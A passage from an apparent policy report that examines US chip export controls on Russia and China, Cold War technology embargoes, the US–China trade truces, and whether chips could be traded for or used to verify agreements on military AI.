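The United States imposed much harsher controls on Russia than on China. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS announced license requirements for a wide range of semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment, and said it would deny most applications. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to the whole country. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others adopted similar controls. The rules for China cover the most advanced chips, whereas those for Russia also cover ordinary chips like those found in missiles and household appliances.

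Russia's position on binding rules has barely changed, although Russia should show a large effect if losing access to chips makes a government less cooperative on military AI. A 2017 Russian paper to the UN expert group argued against a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, partly because no working examples existed. In 2018 Russia joined the United States, Israel and a few others in opposing negotiations on a treaty, and it still opposed them at the convention's review conference in December 2021. Reuters (2026) listed Russia and the United States in March among the countries that considered existing law sufficient.

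Russia had also sided with China on export controls before the invasion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named Russia as a co-sponsor of the first "peaceful uses" resolution in November 2021. Russia then voted for all three versions of the resolution.

Russia's tactics may have become more obstructive. In March 2022, soon after the invasion, it blocked the expert group's agenda, and the members had to meet informally. In November 2026 its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, The News International reports, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a handful of words. The change was clearer in the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, where Russia has vetoed new entries on the control list, according to reports cited by SIPRI. Russia has an obvious reason to retaliate there, because other members could use the new entries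 against it.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the chip controls, because they coincided with the war in Ukraine, the freezing of Russian central bank reserves and the expulsion of Russian diplomats. The Dutch government did not invite Russia to the first REAIM summit because of the invasion, so Russia's absence from the summit's text was not its own decision. The war also gave Russia a stronger reason to avoid limits on military AI, since both sides have used the war to develop drones that can find targets with less human help.

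The comparison is limited in a more basic way because Russia already opposed binding rules before 2022 and had little cooperation left to withdraw. Russia's case shows that a government can refuse such rules without facing severe chip controls, but controls could still affect a government that was willing to accept the rules. China had more cooperation to withdraw, since it had supported a narrow ban and endorsed the first REAIM text.

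Russia also has a much smaller AI industry than China and buys far fewer advanced chips. It would gain less from a deal that traded access to AI chips for limits on weapons, and its leaders probably care more about sanctions on oil and banks. The United States is a closer comparison than Russia for understanding why a leading AI power might reject rules on military AI. It has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons since at least 2018 while having the best supply of AI chips in the world.

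## What happened to arms control under earlier technology embargoes?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main nuclear arms treaties while the West was restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Soviet leaders resented the restrictions, but in the negotiating records examined here they set conditions for treaties other than lifting them, mostly about missile defense and particular weapons. The embargo probably slowed Soviet military technology, and there is little sign that it made Soviet industry more innovative. The comparison with China is loose, because China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was and AI is much harder to count than missiles.

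### How CoCom worked

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish violations. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), attributed its early cohesion to US aid. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to only about $1.8 billion.

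CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They agreed not to sell some of these goods without special permission, limited the quantity of others, and monitored how buyers used the rest. They reviewed the list every few years, and any member could propose changes. American experts assessed each item's military uses, whether the Soviet bloc could get it elsewhere, and whether engineers could copy it by taking it apart. All decisions had to be unanimous.

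| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled in the period that included the start of the Korean War, then shrank by more than half as tensions eased and European members pressed for trade. The reduction complicates the argument in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that such controls expand over time. But the number of items is a crude measure of the list's scope, since one item might be a single machine or a whole class of computers.

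The controls expanded in the late 1970s. A 1976 report for the Pentagon recommended restricting design and manufacturing know-how, which is harder to classify as civilian or military than a finished product is. American presidents also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct, including the trial of a dissident. Officials had political reasons for caution too, since a sale that seemed harmless could become a scandal, as one did when Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment.

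Companies could ask for exceptions, and CoCom rarely refused. It rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet it also made close to half of all requests, largely because its companies led in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, much faster than inflation.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

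In 1987 American officials disclosed that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom rules. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter, so the machines probably do not explain the whole improvement.

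Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. CoCom relied on each government to police its own companies, so one country's lax enforcement gave companies elsewhere a reason to break the rules too.

The sale came to light within months of a National Academy of Sciences study that estimated US controls led to the loss of 188,000 jobs and $9 billion in output each year, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). Some members of Congress wanted trade penalties against the two companies, but allies warned that these could harm cooperation on export controls (*West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). In January 1988 CoCom agreed to police sales more strictly and remove older technology from its list. A diplomat quoted in Reuters' *West Rejects Soviet Calls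 To Ease Trade Controls* (1988) described this as "higher fences around fewer items".

### What the embargo did to Soviet technology

Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics were partly responsible for an American lead of about two to five years.

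The Pentagon later used leaked KGB documents to estimate that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon's mid-1970s figure is at least twice Mountain's. The two estimates may measure different things, but the difference suggests that both are rough, and both came from officials with a reason to emphasize the importance of controls.

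*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than the embargo did. Installing a new process could make factory managers miss their production quotas. Few civilian customers demanded better products, and military inventions seldom spread to civilian factories. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* shows that even when the West did sell technology, the Soviet Union did not always use it. Years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that many sat idle and 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand.

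The Soviet case offers little support for the claim that controls speed up a rival's technology. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) argues that the embargo influenced Soviet computer policy in the 1960s, but much of the Soviet response was theft and copying. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were doing this around the world. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western companies had usually moved on to newer technology.

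Hanson found that importing Western chemical equipment left Soviet plants dependent on further imports rather than self-sufficient. This fits the argument that selling technology to a rival can keep it dependent, but Soviet plants' failure to learn from imports is a poor guide to what Chinese companies would do.

Chinese companies compete with one another and sell worldwide, and they have often turned foreign technology into leading products. China supplies about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. It is therefore more likely than the Soviet Union was to respond to an embargo by developing better technology of its own, as it seems to have done in memory chips and some chipmaking tools.

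China also has more power to resist an embargo than the Soviet bloc had. Trade with the bloc never exceeded about 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with each ally separately, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile.

### Treaties signed under the embargo

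| Year | Arms control | The embargo at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | The ABM Treaty limits missile defenses, and SALT I freezes the number of long-range missile launchers | Loosening |
| 1979–80 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II, and Carter shelves it after the invasion of Afghanistan | Tightening from early 1980 |
| 1987 | The INF Treaty bans a whole class of shorter-range nuclear missiles | Tight |
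| 1991 | START I cuts long-range nuclear weapons | Loosening as the Cold War ends |

CoCom operated throughout these decades, so the treaties show only that an embargo does not rule out arms control. There might have been more treaties, or earlier ones, without the embargo.

Changes in the embargo's strictness are better evidence. The treaties of 1972 and 1991 came as controls were loosening. The easing may have helped, or better relations may have produced both the easing and the treaties. Economic trouble may also have mattered. *The New Balance in Asia* finds that in late 1970 a weak economy made Moscow more interested in both the SALT negotiations and Western technology.

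The 1987 INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the claim that controls discourage cooperation. Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it that December, in the same year that the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair caused an uproar in Washington. CoCom met the next month and ignored Soviet calls to ease the controls. The Soviet legislature still ratified the treaty in May 1988, with no votes against.

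The early 1980s seem to fit the claim better, because Washington tightened its controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and arms control then stalled. But the United States, not the Soviet Union, shelved SALT II. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, recalls several other sources of tension, including Reagan calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". The Soviet Union was also deploying new missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO was preparing to deploy American ones in response.

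Reagan lifted a grain embargo on the Soviet Union in 1981 and sanctions over a gas pipeline in 1982. Soviet negotiators still walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in West Germany. They returned to arms talks in March 1985, although CoCom's controls were still tight. The timing suggests that the missiles mattered more to the talks than trade restrictions did.

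### Did Moscow make treaties depend on trade?

A trade dispute in the 1970s offers a good test, although it concerned tariffs and credit more than technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement in 1972, but Congress then made its benefits conditional on the Soviet Union letting more Jews emigrate. Moscow rejected these terms and repudiated the agreement in January 1975.

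Arms talks continued after the US-Soviet trade agreement collapsed. The collapse would have been an obvious time for Soviet leaders to suspend the talks if they had been making arms control conditional on trade. At Vladivostok in November 1974, they had agreed with President Gerald Ford on the outline of SALT II and planned to resume negotiations in January (Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974)). The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) documents negotiations through the first half of 1975. In a paper written after the collapse, American officials analyzed a new Soviet draft of the arms treaty. They feared that Moscow might take a harder line and wanted to keep SALT from becoming "another trade bill fiasco", according to the Office of the Historian.

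The two sides needed another four years to finish SALT II, but their main disputes were about weapons, especially cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber. Before Vladivostok, Moscow had wanted the treaty to count American nuclear weapons based in Western Europe. It dropped that demand without getting the trade terms it wanted.

Soviet leaders responded to trade incentives on other subjects. A paper held by the Reagan Library argues that they allowed more Jewish emigration partly because they wanted American grain, technology and arms agreements, although they publicly denied this. Because Moscow could trade concessions across subjects, the lack of a trade condition in the arms talks is more informative.

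Gorbachev brought up the embargo at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, after Reagan offered to share the benefits of his planned missile defense system, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even sell his country oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or milk factories. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that his actual conditions for an agreement were that both sides stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and keep research on missile defense in the laboratory.

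In this case, the embargo made an American promise less believable, but it did not become a reason to refuse arms control. Similarly, if Washington promised to share advanced AI later as part of a deal, Chinese officials could reasonably doubt the promise because the US will not sell them the best chips. They could still accept limits that do not depend on such a promise.

When Gorbachev and Reagan met in Moscow on May 30, 1988, Gorbachev again doubted the offer to share SDI, this time citing Washington's refusal to allow inspections of cruise missiles on its warships. The American record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1988) shows him bargaining over missile defense, cruise missiles and verification, but making no demand about trade. This is partly because the two leaders had sent trade to a separate commission, which had met that April. The record also consists of American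 notes of individual meetings, and Soviet leaders may have linked trade and arms control more closely in private.

### NASA and China's space station

American restrictions have clearly reduced space cooperation with China. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies without specific legal permission. Representative Frank Wolf, the law's main sponsor, cited espionage, technology theft and human rights. Congress has repeatedly renewed the ban but allows exceptions when officials certify that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

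China launched the first part of its Tiangong space station in 2021 and finished the basic station in 2022. The 2011 law cannot have started the project, because China had planned a station since 1992 and formally approved the project in 2010. Critics often describe the station as a result of China's exclusion from American projects, and that exclusion probably did strengthen China's case for building its own. However, the United States had not needed the law to keep China out of the International Space Station.

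The law is also weak evidence about a rival's willingness to cooperate, because it restricts the American side and China did not have to refuse anything. Some practical contact survived. In 2021, NASA exchanged data with China's space agency to reduce the risk of their spacecraft colliding around Mars. The chip controls contain no comparable ban on diplomacy. If Congress prohibited American officials from discussing AI safety with China, the space law would be a much closer precedent.

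### How far the analogy goes

The Soviet Union negotiated from strength in the weapons that the treaties covered. It had built thousands of nuclear warheads despite CoCom, and Gorbachev said in 1988 that critics at home objected to INF cuts four times as large as America's. Chip controls, however, restrict technology that China would need to catch up in AI, so Beijing has more reason than Moscow had to fear that a cap would keep it permanently behind.

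Limits on missiles were also easier to verify than limits on military AI would be. SALT I limited launchers, and satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites cannot count AI models, which are files that someone can copy in minutes, or see whether a data center is planning deliveries or selecting targets.

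Even missiles were difficult to verify when they were small, mobile or useful for more than one purpose. A cruise missile on a ship looks much the same from outside whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. In February 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told Gorbachev that Washington could accept a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea but did not know how to verify one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gorbachev proposed inspecting factories, ships and submarines, and complained that the Americans were now afraid of verification.

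The United States and the Soviet Union never solved the problem of verifying limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. START I left these missiles out of its binding limits, and each government instead declared that it would deploy no more than 880, with no inspections to check. Those declarations are more like the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons than like the rest of START I.

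## Can chip controls be traded for agreements on military AI?

Washington and Beijing have already traded export controls for concessions on minerals, tariffs and farm purchases, but not for limits on military AI. In those trades, each government could see whether the other was complying and quickly restore its own restrictions if it was not. A trade of chips for military promises would be much harder to enforce, and Beijing no longer seems eager for the chips Washington is most willing to sell.

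### The trades of 2025

China's first mineral controls, on gallium and germanium, closely followed new chip restrictions in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China also required export licenses for several rare earths. Some carmakers ran short of rare earth magnets within weeks.

Chip policy then became part of the negotiations. In late May, Washington began requiring licenses to sell chip design software to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after talks in London on rare earth shipments. Later that month it promised to license Nvidia's H20 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal on magnets. His remark is unusually direct evidence that Washington used access to an AI chip as a concession.

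The dispute intensified again on September 29 of that year, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS modeled the rule on a Treasury rule that adds owners' stakes together. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a third, the third would face restrictions too.

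On October 9 China announced much broader controls. They covered more rare earths, as well as some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). They also applied to some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Companies would have needed case-by-case approval to use the materials in developing advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Beijing was now citing military AI as a reason to restrict exports, as Washington had done in 2022.

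Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would:

- suspend the October controls
- issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers
- end its investigations of American chip companies
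- buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years.

The United States would cut tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend for a year the affiliates rule and measures against Chinese shipping. According to Wiley, BIS suspended the affiliates rule in return for China delaying the October mineral controls.

The general licenses make exporting easier but leave China's licensing system in place, so the White House overstated the concession when it called them a "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Washington also gave up little on chips. Its list of concessions includes no change to the performance thresholds, the memory controls or the limits on chipmaking tools.

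The list does not mention AI either. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), China raised AI at the meeting as a general area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. They bargained over export controls that same day, but not over AI. Rare earths are an obvious reason. A shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop an American car factory within weeks, whereas Washington had no comparably urgent need for a Chinese promise about military AI.

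Both governments have since extended the truce. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule until January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and China extended its pause on the October mineral controls to the same date. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run *Global Times* on November 9, reported that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. BIS issued its rule on rented chips a week later. The truce evidently protects particular concessions but does not prevent new chip controls.

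When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they again had more to trade in other areas. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before the truce expires.

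### Maximum pressure

McGuire, a former White House official, wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AI safety but keep export controls off the agenda. He would also close the remaining gaps in the controls, including smuggling, rented chips and sales of chipmaking tools. He estimates this could extend the American lead in AI from eight months to 18 or 24.

He argues that China currently believes it can catch up, so it will not accept limits that would slow it down. If the gap grew quickly, he expects Beijing would start to see American AI as a serious threat and would want limits on it, even if it had to accept some itself. Beijing would also be more likely to keep an agreement, because it would fear that superior American AI could detect a violation and help Washington punish it.

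McGuire considers two alternatives and rejects both as gambles. Washington could let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises, or wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities.

The argument is weakest in explaining why the United States would accept limits on its own AI, since McGuire expects China to have little leverage after a successful pressure campaign. A larger lead can make the weaker side more willing to make a deal but the stronger side less willing. Pressure might also deepen Chinese strategists' distrust of arms control.

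The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after BIS announced the rule on rented chips, which gives some support to the more modest claim that Washington can tighten controls without ending talks. But McGuire's theory predicts that Beijing would eventually ask for binding limits on American AI, and it has not publicly done so. McGuire could reply that the policy has not had a fair test, because Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 the same year.

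Even if maximum pressure worked, it might do little to produce agreement on military AI. McGuire is thinking mainly of limits on models that could help criminals or terrorists build weapons, and he expects little from military talks beyond the nuclear statement.

### Looser controls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, favors narrower controls for economic reasons. It argues that lost sales in China leave American chipmakers with less money for research and help their foreign competitors. American suppliers suffered losses after Entity List restrictions, and European and Japanese tool sales rose, which supports this argument. Fudan University cites a report that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20% to around 5%.

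But a falling share is a poor measure of harm because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew greatly over the same period. The argument is stronger for toolmakers, whose foreign competitors could sell products that they could not. The argument also leaves out the military value of slowing China down, which is hard to express in dollars.

The economic case for looser controls is a poor basis for a swap. If a control costs the United States more than it gains, Washington should drop it whether or not Beijing offers anything, and Beijing has little reason to make concessions for a change that American companies are already demanding. Supporters of strict controls, by contrast, think the controls are too valuable to give up for a promise. A swap appeals most to people who think the controls work but a military agreement would be worth more, and neither McGuire nor ITIF takes that view.

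Chinese scholars object to the controls for a different reason. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to contain China and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. Xiao thinks the resulting mistrust has "severely narrowed the space for dialogue" and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward".

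In the same essay, Xiao argues that managed competition can coexist with selective cooperation, and does not say that cooperation must wait until the controls end. Xiao cites the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as proof that the two countries can agree despite their security concerns, and asks both governments to define the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate and to stop expanding them. A stable, clearly limited set of chip controls might satisfy that request, but the American practice since 2022 of issuing a new rule every year would not.

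These views carry some weight because Xiao has taken part in unofficial talks with American experts, but Xiao does not speak for the government. Other Chinese scholars put less emphasis on the controls. Sun Chenghao suggests in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to join the nuclear statement and then extend its principle to other strategic weapons. Sun makes neither step conditional on access to chips.

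### Military talks without chips

The simplest alternative to a swap is to negotiate about military AI separately. In their CNAS paper, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler consider military AI the most manageable AI issue between the two countries, because both want to avoid an accidental war. Other AI issues are harder because the countries' companies compete for customers and their political systems differ on surveillance and misuse.

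Stokes and Remler would start by having experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then move on to discussions of conventional weapons. For instance, the two militaries could decide in advance what to do if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's, or if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target.

American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue offer more detailed ideas in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays led by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, proposes that each military notify the other before exercises with drone swarms. He also suggests that both sides require a person to authorize any use of weapons during routine encounters at sea or in the air, and that both pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems.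 In the same collection, Sun suggests agreeing on prohibited uses of AI and running joint crisis simulations.

Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes an incident channel that officials could use to quickly exchange the time of the event, the systems affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of faked data, and the steps taken to contain it. They would leave blame for later. This would give the channel agreed in September 2026 a practical purpose without requiring either side to buy, sell or count chips.

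Critics worry that talks encourage concessions to Beijing, or that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. Stokes and Remler reply that diplomacy can also deliver warnings, and that the United States already has a published policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without accepting new limits on its weapons. They acknowledge China's poor record of keeping earlier commitments, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Their reply works well for notices and crisis procedures, which help a country even if it doubts the other side's honesty, but less well for a ban on a useful weapon.

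Kahl explains why such bans are hard to check. An inspector would have to distinguish military software from civilian software, and then a drone that uses AI from an identical one that does not. Allowing enough access to tell the difference could expose military secrets. This problem remains whether negotiators keep military AI separate from trade or include chips in the bargain.

Keeping military AI talks separate from chip controls also requires Beijing's consent. The agreements reached since the Geneva talks suggest that Beijing will accept some separation when the commitments are modest.

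### Why a swap is hard

The minerals deal was relatively easy to enforce. If China had held back rare earths, American buyers would have noticed within weeks, and BIS could have reinstated the affiliates rule. If BIS had reinstated it first, China could have stopped the shipments.

Trading chips for a promise is risky for Washington because Beijing could break the promise at any time, and Washington cannot recall chips after delivery. Suppose Washington agreed to deliver 750,000 H200s, about the number it had reportedly cleared by May 2026, in exchange for a Chinese pledge to keep humans in control of certain weapons. If it delivered them all at once, China could break the pledge a month later and keep every chip. Splitting them into ten deliveries of 75,000 would reduce the risk. If China broke the pledge after the third delivery, it would keep 225,000 chips but would not receive the other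 525,000.

Delivering chips in installments helps enforce a Chinese pledge that officers will review targets only if Washington can detect a violation. It cannot see whether an officer reviewed a target or approved whatever the software recommended. China might therefore receive every delivery while ignoring the pledge, or keep the pledge and lose the remaining deliveries because of a false accusation.

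Beijing also has reason to distrust Washington. The H20 reversals of 2025 showed that a Chinese company that planned its data centers around promised American chips could suddenly lose its supply. China could avoid this risk by demanding all the chips in advance, but that would leave Washington with no protection if China then broke the agreement.

Beijing also seems to want the available chips less than it once did. Fudan University attributes Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 partly to the American conditions. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which increased Chinese fears of tampering. Chinese officials may also have thought that importing the chips on these terms would recognize Washington's authority over the supply chain. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025,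 which made refusal easier.

Finished chips are the easiest concession for Washington to make, but China would probably value chipmaking tools, advanced memory or removals from the Entity List more. Washington has stronger reasons to withhold tools, because a machine can produce chips for many years, which makes that concession the hardest to reverse. It also could not offer Dutch or Japanese tools on its own, because those governments have their own license requirements.

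Congress could make a deal even harder. The MATCH Act would give a president much less freedom to offer chipmaking tools, and congressional review of licenses would do the same for chips. In an earlier case, Moscow repudiated the 1972 US–Soviet trade agreement after Congress attached conditions to it. The executive branch is also divided. After the May 2026 summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

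Such a trade would also be unequal. The military commitments Beijing has accepted are short statements with no inspections, and hundreds of thousands of AI chips would be a lot to give for another one. To justify the trade, Washington would have to ask for a much more demanding commitment, such as inspections of military data centers, which the Chinese military has the most reason to refuse.

### Using chips to check an agreement

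Some researchers think chips could make stricter agreements possible by reporting their location or how much computation they had done. These reports could reveal some violations without giving inspectors access to a country's AI models.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures the delay:

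maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometers away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away, but it can seem closer only if someone copies its key or fakes the answer some other way.

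Ansari rates the software version of this method as achievable in the near term, and cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could sign the messages. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind.

Location checks would help enforce the export controls by showing whether a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China. They would do much less for an agreement on military AI, because even a delay of one millisecond only places a chip within a radius of 150 kilometers, which could include both a shopping website's data center and a military command post.

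Usage records would show how much computation each chip had done. A counter in the chip would total its operations, and the chip would sign the total so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Suppose an agreement required governments to declare any training run of more than 10 septillion operations (10 to the 25th power), the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach it in about 29 days. If the counters recorded much more computation than a government had declared, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

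Ansari's assessment shows how far these tools are from being ready:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site holds | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large data center is busy | Available now, but cannot identify AI training by itself |
| Timed location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant usage counter | How much calculation a chip has done | Needs research |
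| Secure proof of a chip's workload | Whether a particular program ran | Needs research, especially for large clusters |

The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. A stronger design would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it, but no working prototype exists. Software can also recognize AI training from a data center's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one system, but researchers have not systematically tested such systems against operators who disguise their work.

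Reliable hardware counters would help verify a cap on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks, but they could not confirm that a person approved each strike. Many military uses also need too few chips to be noticeable in the total. Hardware checks would therefore be more useful for an agreement on advanced AI in general than for most of the military limits now under discussion.

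### Why China distrusts the hardware

The same technology could solve the problem of recalling chips. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip needs a digital license that is renewed regularly, and it falls to 1% of its normal performance when the license expires. Washington could sell China chips with such licenses and stop renewing them if Beijing broke its promise.

Beijing would have a strong reason not to buy chips that the United States could slow remotely over a treaty violation, because the United States could also slow them during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials also had a commercial reason to raise the issue, since they were trying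 to steer buyers toward domestic products, but the fear is reasonable when American policymakers openly discuss remote controls.

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, because many governments would refuse to give one country so much power over their computing. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown. Others would use a published circuit design for the guard processor, so that Chinese engineers could check it for hidden functions. The engineers would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design, for example by taking apart randomly chosen samples. A meter that only recorded use and could not stop the chip would be easier to accept, but it would not solve the recall problem.

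American meters would also miss chips made in China. An agreement would have to cover them with either Chinese meters, which Washington would distrust for the same reasons, or inspectors, who can count chips from any manufacturer. Inspectors need no new technology, but both governments would have to let them in.
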